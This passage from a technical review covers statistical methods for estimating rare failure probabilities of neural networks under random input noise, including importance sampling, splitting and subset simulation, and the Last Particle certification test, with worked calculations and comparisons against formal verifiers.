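In a real sample, the draw closest to the right length then gets most of the total weight, which is called weight collapse. Sanz-Alonso and Wang cite early results showing that the largest share of the weight held by any one draw tends to 1 unless the number of draws grows exponentially with dimension. With 10,000 draws and 3,072 features, the average weight in the sample would typically be below 10^−30 instead of 1, and an estimate of p from those draws would be too low by a similar factor.

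Shifting the noise can work much better. Suppose that the model fails when one particular feature moves up by more than 5 standard deviations, so that p = 2.9 × 10^−7. Plain Monte Carlo needs 3.5 × 10^8 draws for a 10% relative error. Now let the proposal move the mean of that feature from 0 to 5 and leave the other features alone. Half of the draws then fail. If x is the value of the shifted feature, the weight is exp(12.5 − 5x), because the densities of all the other features cancel. The integral for R comes to

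R = e^25 (1 − Φ(10)) / p² ≈ 6.7.

A 10% error therefore requires 100 × 5.7, or about 570 draws. Since d does not appear in the calculation, the number of draws is the same for any number of features.

### A missed failure region

Suppose the model also fails when the same feature moves down by more than 5 standard deviations. The true failure probability doubles to 5.7 × 10^−7. The shifted proposal almost never samples the new region, because a draw centred on 5 falls below −5 with probability 8 × 10^−24. A test with 570 draws still gives about 2.9 × 10^−7, which is now half the true value, and the relative error computed from the draws is still about 10%.

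The estimate is still right on average, but only because about one draw in 10^23 lands in the second region and has a weight of more than 10^16. With these draws included, R is about 10^23, and a true 10% error would take 10^25 draws, compared with 1.7 × 10^8 for plain Monte Carlo. Adding a second failure region thus makes the proposal far worse than plain sampling, although it was 600,000 times more efficient when there was only one.

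The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals N if all weights are the same and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that it is roughly N divided by the average squared weight, after scaling the weights to average 1. It is good at detecting the collapse caused by widening every feature. It cannot detect the missed region, because it uses only the weights of perturbations that the tester has drawn. If one counts only failing draws, the 570 draws have an effective sample size of about 85, whether the second region exists or not.

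The effective sample size computed from the weights of all the draws does not help either. It would be about two or three in both cases, because the rare draws near zero have enormous weights. When there is one failure region, this low value is a false alarm, because those draws do not fail and so contribute nothing to the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) warn more generally, in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, that a variance estimated from the same draws is an unreliable sign that the estimate has converged.

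### How many draws are necessary

Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the gap between the proposal and the zero-variance proposal by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a failure test it is

D = the average of ln(q_F(u)/g(u)) over failing perturbations u.

Their theorem puts the necessary and sufficient number of draws at about e^D, provided that the logarithm is usually close to its average. It has two halves, in which t measures how far N is from the threshold:

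- If N = e^(D+t), the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(q_F/g) > D + t/2).
- If N = e^(D−t), the chance that the estimate reaches a fraction 1 − δ of the true p is at most e^(−t/2) + P(ln(q_F/g) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

The probabilities P refer to a random failing perturbation. With too few draws, the estimate is therefore likely to be too low, which would make the model look safer than it is.

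For plain Monte Carlo, q_F/g equals 1/p at every failure, so D = ln(1/p) and the threshold e^D is 1/p, the expected number of draws until the first failure. Both probabilities in the theorem are then zero. The first bound guarantees an error of at most 10% after 10,000/p draws, although the exact calculation shows that 100/p are enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds, so the theorem is more useful for finding the order of magnitude than for planning a test.

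Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives a simple reason why the required sample size grows exponentially with D. The KL divergence between any set of N weights and N equal weights is at most ln N, and it reaches ln N when one draw has all the weight. If D is larger than ln N, the sample cannot represent a distribution so far from the proposal.

The table applies the threshold to a model with 3,072 features that fails when one of them exceeds 5 standard deviations. The rows with a wrong shift direction use the best possible shift length and follow from a formula in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*.

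| Proposal | Threshold e^D |
|---|---|
| Same as the perturbation distribution | 3.5 million |
| Variance 1.5 in the failing feature only | 48,000 |
| Variance 1.5 in all features | 6 × 10^52 |
| Mean shifted to 5 in the failing feature | 5 |
| Mean shifted in a direction 26° off | 65 |
| Mean shifted in a direction 60° off | 120,000 |
| Mean shifted in a random direction | 3.5 million |

Widening the sampling distribution along the right feature improves the estimate, but widening it along the other 3,071 features as well ruins it. Shifting the distribution in a random direction does not help, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the relevant one. The hard part of importance sampling with many features is therefore finding the right direction, after which the sampling can take little compute.

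The variance gives a more pessimistic estimate of the number of draws needed than the KL divergence does. For variance 1.5 in all features, the average squared weight was about 10^78, but the KL threshold for the weights to average 1 is about 10^48 draws. With 100 features, the two figures are 360 and 37. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that the variance often implies far more draws than good performance requires, because extremely rare draws can dominate it.

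They also work out a case in which every feature matters. Restated as a failure test, their example is a model with 100 yes-or-no features, each set by a fair coin, that fails if at least 90 of them are "yes". The natural proposal makes each feature "yes" with probability 0.9. Direct calculation gives a failure probability of 1.5 × 10^−17, a threshold of about 5 draws, and a 10% error after about 510 draws. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10^18 draws for the same accuracy. The paper instead gives a failure probability of about 10^−45 and a threshold of about 10^28 draws, which they call impossible, but both figures appear to be slips. Importance sampling can therefore work well even if a failure involves all 100 features, as long as the proposal shifts their probabilities in the right way.

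The condition that the logarithm stays close to its average is important. With two opposite failure regions and a proposal shifted towards one, D is 26.9 and e^D is about 5 × 10^11, yet no sample of that size would find the second region. The ratio q_F/g is near 3 for half of the failures and near 10^23 for the other half, so its logarithm is far from the average in both halves. The theorem still holds, but its upper bound is not useful until N is far larger than e^D.

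Beh and colleagues close this gap with an exact condition. They consider a sequence of increasingly hard problems, in which failures may become rarer and features more numerous. The estimate divided by p converges to 1 if and only if (q_F/g)/N, evaluated at a random failing perturbation, converges to zero in probability. N must therefore become much larger than q_F/g at nearly every failure. In the example with two regions, the condition correctly requires more than 10^23 draws.

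### Which dimension matters

*Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) calls a claim about the effect of dimension "vacuous unless 'dimension' is defined precisely". It studies problems in which scientists infer an unknown quantity, such as the state of the atmosphere, from noisy measurements. The proposal distribution represents what the scientists believed before measuring, and the target distribution represents what they should believe afterwards. The unknown may consist of a billion numbers, but if the measurements carry information about only a few combinations of them, the two distributions differ in only a few directions. For linear problems with Gaussian noise, the paper defines an intrinsic dimension that measures how informative the data are, and shows that the number of samples needed depends more closely on this dimension than on the number of unknowns.

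A similar distinction applies to failure tests. If the proposal widens the noise in only 2 of 3,072 features, the average squared weight is 1.06², or 1.125, and the other 3,070 features do not increase it. But a low effective dimension is not enough, because the proposal must also leave the noise unchanged in the irrelevant directions. In the test where one feature decides whether the model fails, the effective dimension is 1, and widening the noise in all the features still requires 6 × 10^52 draws.

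Structural engineers met this problem early because they estimate failure probabilities for buildings and bridges with many uncertain parameters. Au and Beck (2003), in *Importance sampling in high dimensions*, found that proposals centred on design points, the most likely failing points, remain usable with many Gaussian parameters if their covariance stays close to that of the original distribution. This is consistent with the harm done by widening the proposal. Proposals built around randomly sampled failures were generally not usable.

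The second finding arises because a random failing perturbation also contains ordinary noise in all the features unrelated to the failure. Centring the proposal on that perturbation shifts each of those features by about one standard deviation, which adds about ½ per feature to D. With 99 such features, the threshold increases by a factor of about 3 × 10^21. A tester who finds one failing input by chance should therefore work out which part of the perturbation caused the failure and centre the proposal on that part.

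Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) were more pessimistic in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*. They questioned the importance of the design point when the failure boundary is strongly curved, and concluded that choosing a good fixed proposal is practically impossible for general high-dimensional problems. For example, suppose a model with 3,072 features fails whenever the length of the noise vector exceeds 60. Every direction then contains an equally likely design point, and a proposal shifted towards one of them misses nearly all the failures.

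Yet this problem is easy for a tester who knows the shape of the failure region. The failure probability is about 8 × 10^−11, and widening every feature to variance 1.17 gives draws a typical length of 60 and estimates the probability with a 10% error in fewer than a thousand draws. Widening every feature is close to ideal here because their combined length causes the failure, but it would be disastrous if a single feature did. So "practically impossible" is fair if the tester has to choose a proposal without knowing how the model fails, as is usual with a black-box model.

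### Exponential tilting and control variates

Exponential tilting reweights a distribution towards a rare event. For Gaussian noise, it moves the mean, usually to the most likely failing perturbation. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond exponential tilting* that, for a fixed number of draws, the relative error of tilting grows like ε^(−1/4) as the noise variance ε shrinks and the failure region stays fixed.

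This growth is slow. In the example with one failing feature, moving the boundary from 5 to 10 standard deviations lowers p from 2.9 × 10^−7 to 7.6 × 10^−24 but raises the draws needed for a 10% error only from about 570 to about 1,200. Li and colleagues nevertheless improve on it. One of their proposals follows the curvature of the failure boundary and uses an exponential distribution, instead of a Gaussian, for the distance beyond it. Its relative error shrinks as failures become rarer, at least near the most likely failing point. They compared six methods on a random process described by 4,000 independent Gaussian inputs, using 100,000 simulated paths per estimate. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 5 × 10^−203, and plain Monte Carlo became unusable for the smallest probabilities.

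Li and colleagues also use a control variate, a second quantity computed from the same draws, whose true average is known. If the control comes out too high and tends to rise and fall with the estimate, the tester lowers the estimate accordingly. The best size of correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the estimate and the control. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and 0.99 leaves 2%. Li and colleagues replace the true failure boundary with a quadratic approximation, for which a formula gives the failure probability. Their control is the weighted estimate of that probability. This keeps the relative error of tilting bounded as ε shrinks, but an approximation around one failing point does not help find a separate failure region.

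All these results require the gradient of the score function, a smooth failure boundary and a single most likely failing point that dominates the rest. Li and colleagues say that the last condition is hard to check in high dimension, and that tilting can be worse than plain Monte Carlo when the condition fails. A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, is piecewise linear, so it does not exactly satisfy the smoothness assumption.

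### Fitting a proposal by cross-entropy

If the tester does not know where failures are, the cross-entropy method can learn a proposal in stages. It uses a score function, which says how near an input is to failure:

1. Draw perturbations from the current proposal and run the model on them.
2. Set a cut-off that only the highest scores pass, for example the top fifth.
3. Refit the proposal to the perturbations above the cut-off, using their importance weights.
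4. Repeat until the cut-off reaches the failure boundary, and then use the final proposal to estimate p.

Uribe and colleagues derive the refitting step from the KL divergence. Minimising D over a family of proposals is the same as maximising the average of L(u) ln g(u) under the perturbation distribution. For a Gaussian proposal, the solution has the same mean and covariance as the failing perturbations.

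A covariance matrix for 3,072 features has about 4.7 million separate entries to estimate, and the weights used in the fitting can collapse. Uribe and colleagues say that earlier families of distributions designed for high dimension work only up to around a hundred features. They propose finding a failure-informed subspace, a small set of directions that determine whether a failure occurs. The method replaces the abrupt change from pass to failure with a smooth function, collects gradients of that function's logarithm, and picks the directions in which those gradients are largest on average. It then fits a Gaussian in those directions only and keeps the original distribution in all the others.

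This avoids the harm of disturbing irrelevant features, but it requires gradients and a failure region with few important directions. Uribe and colleagues tried it on two algebraic problems and on a structure whose stiffness varies randomly from place to place. Li and colleagues compared several methods, including a related one that fitted a Gaussian in an 8-dimensional subspace of the 4,000 inputs. Its relative error stayed roughly constant as failures became rarer, but they had to plot the median of 20 repetitions because an occasional run gave a very large error.

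Even the best-fitting Gaussian proposal can be unsafe. Beh and colleagues study the Gaussian that minimises D for a flat failure boundary. As the boundary moves away, D tends to ½ ln(2π/e), or about 0.42, so the threshold e^D is only about 1.5 draws. But the variance of the fitted Gaussian in the failing direction tends to zero, because failures concentrate just beyond the boundary. Far past the boundary, its density falls so fast that the weights grow without limit, and the estimate has infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once there are enough draws for plain Monte Carlo to work, it may converge faster than importance sampling with this Gaussian.

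### Dominating points for networks and forests

In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) search for all failure regions to avoid missing any. Their method covers random forests and neural networks made of ReLU, convolution, pooling and normalisation layers, with inputs drawn from a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. For a classifier, they score each input by the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score.

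A dominating point is the most likely point of a failure region that lies entirely on the far side of a flat surface through that point. If the whole failure region has this shape, a single shift is efficient. Otherwise, the method divides the region and finds one point for each part:

1. Find the most likely failing input by mixed-integer programming, a form of exact optimisation that can represent the on-off behaviour of ReLUs and the branches of decision trees.
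2. Add a constraint that excludes everything beyond the flat surface through that point.
3. Search again among the remaining failing inputs, and stop when none are left.
4. Use a mixture of Gaussians as the proposal, with one centred on each point found.

For the model that fails above 5 and below −5, the search would find both points. An equal mixture of the two shifts then gives a 10% error with the same 570 draws that were enough for one region. Bai and colleagues prove that the number of draws grows more slowly than any power of 1/p as the failure threshold rises. They also demonstrate the method on a classification model built from a public dataset.

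This is a much stronger guarantee than sampling alone can provide, because the optimisation covers the entire input space. But the tester needs the model's internal weights and has to solve a series of exact optimisation problems, similar to those used in formal verification. The number of problems depends on the shape of the failure region. If failure means that any of 3,072 features moves more than 5 standard deviations in either direction, there are 6,144 dominating points. Here p is about 0.18%, and plain Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error in about 57,000 draws without any search. If failure means that the noise vector exceeds a set length, every point on a sphere is equally likely and no finite list of dominating points is complete.

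### Mixtures with a limit on how narrow they can be

Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, set out to prevent importance-sampling estimates from having infinite variance. In one dimension, the integral for R contains q²/g. If q has variance 1 and g has variance σ², this ratio behaves like exp(−x² + x²/(2σ²)) far from the centre, which shrinks only if σ² is greater than ½. When they fitted a Gaussian to the event that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, the best fit by cross-entropy had a variance of 0.047, well below this threshold. They prove that a mixture of Gaussians gives an estimate with finite variance if the covariance of each component exceeds half the original covariance in every direction.

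Their method first moves the mixture towards the failures in stages, without importance weights, and then refines it under this constraint. The refinement minimises either the forward KL divergence, which averages over failing perturbations as the cross-entropy method does, or the reverse KL divergence, which averages over draws from the proposal. The table gives relative errors for mixtures of 16 components and 100,000 final draws. Fitting took another 25,000 draws per round. The values for plain Monte Carlo come from its relative-error formula.

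| Test problem | Features | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate failure regions | 2 | 4.8 × 10^−6 | 144% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Sum of correlated asset prices | 10 | 4.7 × 10^−4 | 15% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Powell function (strongly curved) | 40 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 56% | 4.3% | 18% |
| Image classifier with perturbed weights | 62 | 6.0 × 10^−5 | 41% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
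| Flat boundary | 100 | 2.3 × 10^−4 | 21% | 0.6% | 19% |

The reverse form did well throughout. The forward form was excellent in low dimension, but with 100 features it was hardly better than plain Monte Carlo. In a version of the classifier problem with 174 variables, the errors were 0.7% for the reverse form and 14.5% for the forward form.

We can learn less about high dimension from these results than the number of variables suggests. The classifier tests perturb groups of the network's weights, not its inputs, and they replace the change in the loss with a linear approximation. The problems with 62, 100 and 174 variables therefore have flat boundaries and an effective dimension of 1. For the problem with 100 variables, shifting the mean straight to the boundary gives an error of 0.63% with 100,000 draws, so the mixture had essentially learned that shift. The Powell function is the only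 problem with more than 10 variables and a curved boundary, and its error was several times larger.

Lorek and colleagues also ran a public implementation of Safe-ICE, a competing cross-entropy method. It gave good estimates with 2 features and reasonable ones with 4. On the Powell function with 40 features it returned 9 × 10^−24, whereas the reference value was 3.2 × 10^−5.

Finite variance did not ensure accurate estimates. Another comparison on the flat boundary with 100 features used a standard cross-entropy method with the covariance constraint added, so that the theorem applied. Over 20 runs, its estimates ranged from 2 × 10^−9 to 8 × 10^−4, while the true value was 2.3 × 10^−4. None of the runs crashed or returned zero, so a single run would have given no obvious sign of a problem.

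The constrained mixture can also miss failure regions, as Lorek and colleagues acknowledge. In a two-dimensional example with three peaks, it placed components on all three, while 1,000 runs of simple gradient hill-climbing ended at the first peak 499 times, at the second 501 times, and never at the third. But with 3,072 features, 16 components with full covariance matrices have about 75 million parameters, and fitting them would take an enormous number of failing draws.

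An older safeguard is to take a fixed share of the draws from the original perturbation distribution. If the share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the example with failures on both sides and a proposal shifted to one side, this reduces the number of draws needed for a true 10% error from 10^25 to about 9 × 10^8, which is still five times as many as plain Monte Carlo needs. The safeguard limits the damage from a bad proposal but does not reveal that the proposal is bad. A test with 570 draws would take about 57 from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them lands in the missed region is less than 1 in 50,000.

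## Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Importance sampling needs a proposal that already points towards the failures, whereas splitting approaches them gradually. It replaces one rare event with a series of likelier ones, each a little closer to failure than the last, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Every sample counts equally, so no importance weights can collapse. The tester has to supply a score function that rises on the way to a failure and a way to move samples without distorting their distribution, and most of the method's problems come from one of these two requirements.

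### The algorithm

Webb and colleagues adapted splitting to neural networks. As in Bai and colleagues' method, the score for a classifier is the best rival class's output minus the original class's, and it reaches zero when the label changes. The tester chooses a number of samples N and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw N perturbations from the perturbation distribution, run the model on each, and compute the scores.
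2. Sort the scores and set a level that only the top tenth reach. If more than a tenth of the samples already fail, set the level to zero.
3. Record the fraction of samples at or above the level, which is 0.1 except at the last level.
4. Discard the other samples, and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
5. Move each copy by many small random steps, never letting its score drop below the level.
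6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, and then multiply all the recorded fractions.

The product estimates p because

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_(K−1)),

where s is the score, K is the number of levels and L₁, L₂, … are the levels themselves.

Step 5 runs a Markov chain, a random process in which each position depends only on the one before. From the current perturbation u, the algorithm proposes a nearby perturbation v and rejects v if its score is below the level. Otherwise it accepts v with probability q(v)/q(u), or always if v is at least as likely as u. After enough moves, each copy is close to an independent draw from the perturbation distribution restricted to inputs above the level. A chain that needs few moves to get there is said to mix quickly.

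### Measuring a probability of one in a trillion

Suppose that p is 10^−12 and the tester uses 10,000 samples at each level. If each level keeps a tenth of its samples, twelve levels are needed, because 0.1^12 = 10^−12. The fraction kept at each level is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate of a probability of 0.1, with relative variance 0.9/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.0009. If the levels are independent, the twelve relative variances add up to about 0.0108, so the relative error of the product is about 10%.

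With 1,000 moves per sample, each level takes 10 million runs of the model, and twelve levels take about 120 million. Plain Monte Carlo needs 10^14 runs to reach the same error. At a thousand runs per second, splitting takes 33 hours, while plain Monte Carlo takes about 3,200 years.

With a fixed number of samples and moves per level, the computation needed for splitting grows like log(1/p). The error also rises slowly as levels are added, so keeping it at 10% makes the computation grow like the square of log(1/p), which is still very slow. For the flat boundary tested with noise of fixed total length, where p was 2 × 10^−29 with 3,072 features, splitting needs only 29 levels. When p falls exponentially with d, the number of levels grows only in proportion to d.

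Structural engineers know the method as subset simulation, after work by Au and Beck in 2001. Their version is much cheaper. Each survivor starts a chain of about ten states, and every state counts as a sample, so the example above takes about 110,000 runs instead of 120 million. The drawback is that neighbouring states in a chain resemble each other. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, give the usual formula for the effect on the error:

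(relative error)² ≈ Σ (1 − Pᵢ)(1 + λᵢ)/(Pᵢ N).

Here Pᵢ is the conditional probability at level i, and λᵢ measures how correlated the samples are. Independent samples have λᵢ = 0, which gives the same 10% error as before. If λᵢ is 3 at every level, the error doubles to about 21%.

### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. It has only six inputs, and formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated and 328 could not. For each property, they ran splitting with 10,000 samples and 1,000 moves, and plain sampling with 10 billion draws. Both methods returned zero for all 328 properties that could not be violated. Plain sampling also returned zero for 8 of the 172 that could be violated, while splitting found violations of all 172. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds,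 compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling.

Ten billion draws without a failure put p below 3 × 10^−10 by the 3/N rule, so those eight properties were probably extremely hard to violate by chance. The two estimates agreed closely for more common violations, where plain sampling was reliable. This is good evidence that the algorithm works, but a test with six inputs provides little evidence about the effect of dimension.

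Webb and colleagues therefore tested small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs, 3,072 numbers each). They added uniform noise to every pixel, up to a set limit. On MNIST, 250 moves per sample gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more moves for comparable results. They also tested a network with about 2 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and matched plain estimates that took about an hour.

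These comparisons cover only noise levels at which plain sampling could find failures. For rarer failures, the evidence for the estimates is that they stabilized as the number of moves increased, but they could also stabilize if the chain were stuck in the wrong place.

### Slow mixing in high dimension

CIFAR-10 and MNIST differ in more than their number of features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of dimension. But there is a simple reason to expect dimension to matter. Suppose every feature has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and each move adds a random step of standard deviation h to every feature. The squared length of the perturbation then grows by h²d on average, which makes the proposal less likely than the current point by a typical factor of exp(−h²d/2). With h = 0.1, a chain accepts about 92% of moves with 4 features, 78% with 32, 16% with 784 and 0.6% with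 3,072, before counting any moves rejected because of their score.

To keep the acceptance rate up, h has to shrink like 1/√d. A random walk covers a distance proportional to h times the square root of the number of moves, so the number of moves needed grows in proportion to d. CIFAR-10 would need about four times as many moves as MNIST. This linear growth is mild compared with the exponential growth in the number of points needed to cover the space.

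Huang, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of moves needed also grows as failures become rarer. They used subset simulation to estimate how often a small perturbation changes the explanation of an image classifier's prediction but not the prediction itself, or the reverse. When the probability was about 2%, 100 moves were enough. They checked their estimates against 10^8 plain draws, but this is weak evidence for the rarest events, because at the probabilities they mention, between e^−17 and e^−18, that many draws yield only about two to four failures.

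The moves are easy to overlook when counting model runs. For one MNIST case with a probability near 5 × 10^−6, Huang, Zhao and colleagues list 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for plain sampling. The 15,000 appears to be six levels of 2,500 samples, without the 250 moves used to produce each new sample. With those moves included, subset simulation needs about 3 million runs, so the reduction is roughly fourfold instead of 750-fold. In their rarest case, with a probability near 2 × 10^−31, the correction makes no practical difference because subset simulation needs about 20 million runs and plain sampling needs 5 × 10^31.

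*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, a 2015 tutorial, offers more encouraging evidence. It applied the method to a high-dimensional linear problem with a known answer, and the average of 100 runs was close to that answer. However, this is about the easiest high-dimensional problem there is, because a linear score has an effective dimension of 1 and rises steadily all the way to failure.

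### The Last Particle test

Often the tester only wants to know whether p is below some acceptable limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, built a test for this on a variant of splitting called Last Particle, which removes one sample at a time:

1. Draw N samples, which they call particles, and score them.
2. Set the level at the lowest score. If even the lowest is positive, stop and refuse to certify the model.
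3. Replace the lowest particle with a copy of another one, and move the copy t times while keeping its score above the level.
4. Repeat from step 2. If m iterations pass without a stop, certify that p is below the chosen limit.

Each replacement lowers the logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/N on average. Getting down to a failure region of probability p therefore takes about N ln(1/p) replacements, and the exact number follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. The test wrongly certifies a model when the number needed is at least m, which happens with probability

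P(false certificate) = (1/(m − 1)!) ∫ t^(m−1) e^(−t) dt,

where t is the variable of integration, running from 0 to N ln(1/p). (The integrals printed in the paper have t^m in place of t^(m−1), but the formula next to them in terms of the gamma function is correct.) The tester picks m so that this probability equals a chosen error rate when p is exactly at the limit. It is lower for any larger p.

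For two particles and an error rate of 1%, m is 64 at a limit of 10^−10 and 167 at a limit of 10^−30. The number of model runs thus grows like log(1/p), whereas plain sampling needs 10^20 times as many draws for the stricter limit. With 40 moves per replacement, the test at the stricter limit takes at most about 6,700 model runs.

Two particles are enough for a test that takes little compute, but they make it very conservative. The table applies the formula to a limit of 10^−30 with a 1% error rate.

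| Particles | Iterations m | p at which a model passes half the time | p at which it passes 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 | 10^−36 | 10^−43 |
| 20 | 1,470 | 10^−32 | 10^−34 |

Tit and colleagues report that their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues. Part of the saving comes from seeking a yes-or-no answer instead of a precise estimate of p. Two particles can support such an answer, but they would measure a p near 10^−30 only to within a factor of several hundred.

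They also improved the chain's moves. From a perturbation u, the chain proposes (u + hz)/√(1 + h²), where z is fresh Gaussian noise. If u has variance 1 in every feature, so does the proposal, whatever the number of features. Only the score can then cause a rejection. At a flat boundary, the score depends on a single direction, so the step size no longer has to shrink as d grows. The same scheme works for uniform noise, which one can produce by transforming Gaussian draws. A failure region that is narrow in many directions would still force small steps.

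ImageNet photographs have about 150,000 numbers each at the usual size. At a limit of 10^−15 and the lowest noise level, the test needed an average of 1,537 runs per image for ResNet50, a standard network, and certified 81 of 100 images. There was no independent answer to compare with, so these results demonstrate the test's speed but not its accuracy.

The error formula assumes that every replacement is an independent draw above the level, which is exactly true only after infinitely many moves. This assumption is strong with two particles, because the replacement always starts as a copy of the other particle. After the first iteration, both particles descend from a single random draw, and the test explores only the neighbourhood that its moves can reach from there.

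### Moves that follow the gradient

A chain can use the slope of the function it is sampling from to guide its steps. The University of Helsinki's *Chapter 13 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC)* recommends this especially in high dimension, where a random walk has many more wrong directions to take. In the simplest version, the Langevin algorithm, every step combines random noise with a push towards higher probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gives the sample momentum, so it travels far before the next accept-or-reject decision.

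Neural networks suit these methods because one backward pass gives the slope for all d features and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), the successor to Last Particle, uses such gradients to estimate p. The tester then needs access to the model's internals, which the original test does not require. The hard cut-off at each level also gives no slope to follow, so a gradient method has to replace it with a function that rises smoothly towards failure.

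Most of the networks in these tests use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which may reduce the benefit of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Dinh, Ho and Nguyen (2024) proved in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* that the kinks in such networks raise the error of one simulation step from order ε³ to order ε, where ε is the step size. Larger errors mean more rejections or smaller steps. The theorem covers only chains that sample a network's weights, but a ReLU network also has kinks as a function of its inputs, so something similar probably happens in robustness tests.

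Another way to use gradients is to drop splitting and find failures first with an adversarial attack. Tit and Furon (2024) did this in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* and reported accurate estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the attack and cannot handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet.

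### Comparison with formal verification

Last Particle is complete, meaning that it certifies every model that cannot fail. It is not sound, because a sound verifier never certifies a model that can fail, and Last Particle certifies models whose failures are rare enough.

Tit and colleagues compared Last Particle with a complete and sound verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They tested five properties for each network, for a total of 225 cases. The verifier proved 107 safe, found 112 unsafe, and gave no answer for the other 6. With two particles and a limit of 10^−50, Last Particle certified all 107 safe cases but also 9 of the 112 unsafe ones. Its decisions were identical in ten repetitions.

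The paper attributes this to the limit of 10^−50 being too high. But the networks have only five inputs, so the failure regions would have to be remarkably small. If the inputs are uniform, a region with probability 10^−50 could be a box with each side one ten-billionth of that input's range. It seems more likely that the two particles repeatedly climbed towards a high but safe score and got stuck, or that some failures occur only on a set with no volume. If the particles got stuck, lowering the limit would not help.

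On MNIST, Last Particle, with a limit of 10^−35, was compared with DeepPoly, a verifier that is sound but incomplete. DeepPoly encloses all possible outputs in a simpler shape. If that shape contains a failure, DeepPoly cannot determine whether the network can produce that failure. The noise could change each pixel by up to the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Largest change per pixel | Images that DeepPoly proved safe | Images that Last Particle certified |
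|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 82% | 99% |
| 0.03 | 62% | 97% |
| 0.06 | 28% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 85% |

At the largest noise level, DeepPoly's 22% are images around which no failure exists, while Last Particle's 85% are images around which random noise almost never causes one. Because the two percentages measure different things, the gap does not mean that the statistical test was nearly four times as good. The true share of failure-free images is at least 22% and, apart from random errors in the test, at most 85%. The 63% in between may or may not have failures that an attacker could find.

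Some newer verifiers prove statements about probabilities directly. *BaB-prob* (2025) checks whether a network keeps its margin under Gaussian noise with at least a given probability, and its results matched the known answers on two toy networks. The main experiments set that probability at 95%. Proof is better than statistical confidence, but sampling takes very little compute at this level, because 59 random draws without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that p is below 5%.

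### Flat and misleading scores

Splitting can only be as good as its score. In the extreme case where the tester sees only the predicted label, the score is −1 for every pass and +1 for every failure, so there is no top tenth to select. In Webb and colleagues' algorithm, every sample then ties at the level, the recorded fraction is 1, and the loop can run forever.

Last Particle can do worse and certify a model that fails far more often than the limit allows. With a pass/fail score, it rejects every proposal that does not fail, so a run with two particles, 167 iterations and 40 moves, the settings for a limit of 10^−30, amounts to about 6,700 plain draws. If the true failure probability p is 1 in 100,000, none of these draws fails in at least 93% of runs, and the test certifies that p is below 10^−30. The error formula does not apply here because it assumes that the score varies continuously.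 A score made from rounded probabilities can cause the same problem when the classifier is so confident that many of them round to exactly 0 or 1. Raw network outputs, before the conversion to probabilities, are safer.

A score can also vary smoothly and still lead the samples the wrong way. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, gives a system that fails if one Gaussian variable rises above 5 or another falls below −4. Almost all of the failure probability of 3.2 × 10^−5 comes from the second condition. Subset simulation estimates this probability correctly when the score measures the distance to each boundary. Breitung then replaces the second distance with an S-shaped curve that reaches zero at the same place but is nearly flat near the centre. This does not change which samples fail, but the samples now move towards the first boundary,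 and the estimate is 2.9 × 10^−7, about 110 times too low.

The formula as printed would not produce the error that Breitung describes. Its curve stays within half a unit of zero, so the second condition looks closer to failure from the start and correctly attracts the samples. A curve several times larger would produce the error. Either way, two scores that agree on every failure can give very different estimates.

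*Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) looks at a similar problem, in which the score at first improves fastest in a direction away from the most likely failures. Across 100 runs, the estimates formed two separate clusters. Estimates from runs that missed the important region were far too low, while those from runs that found it tended to be too high.

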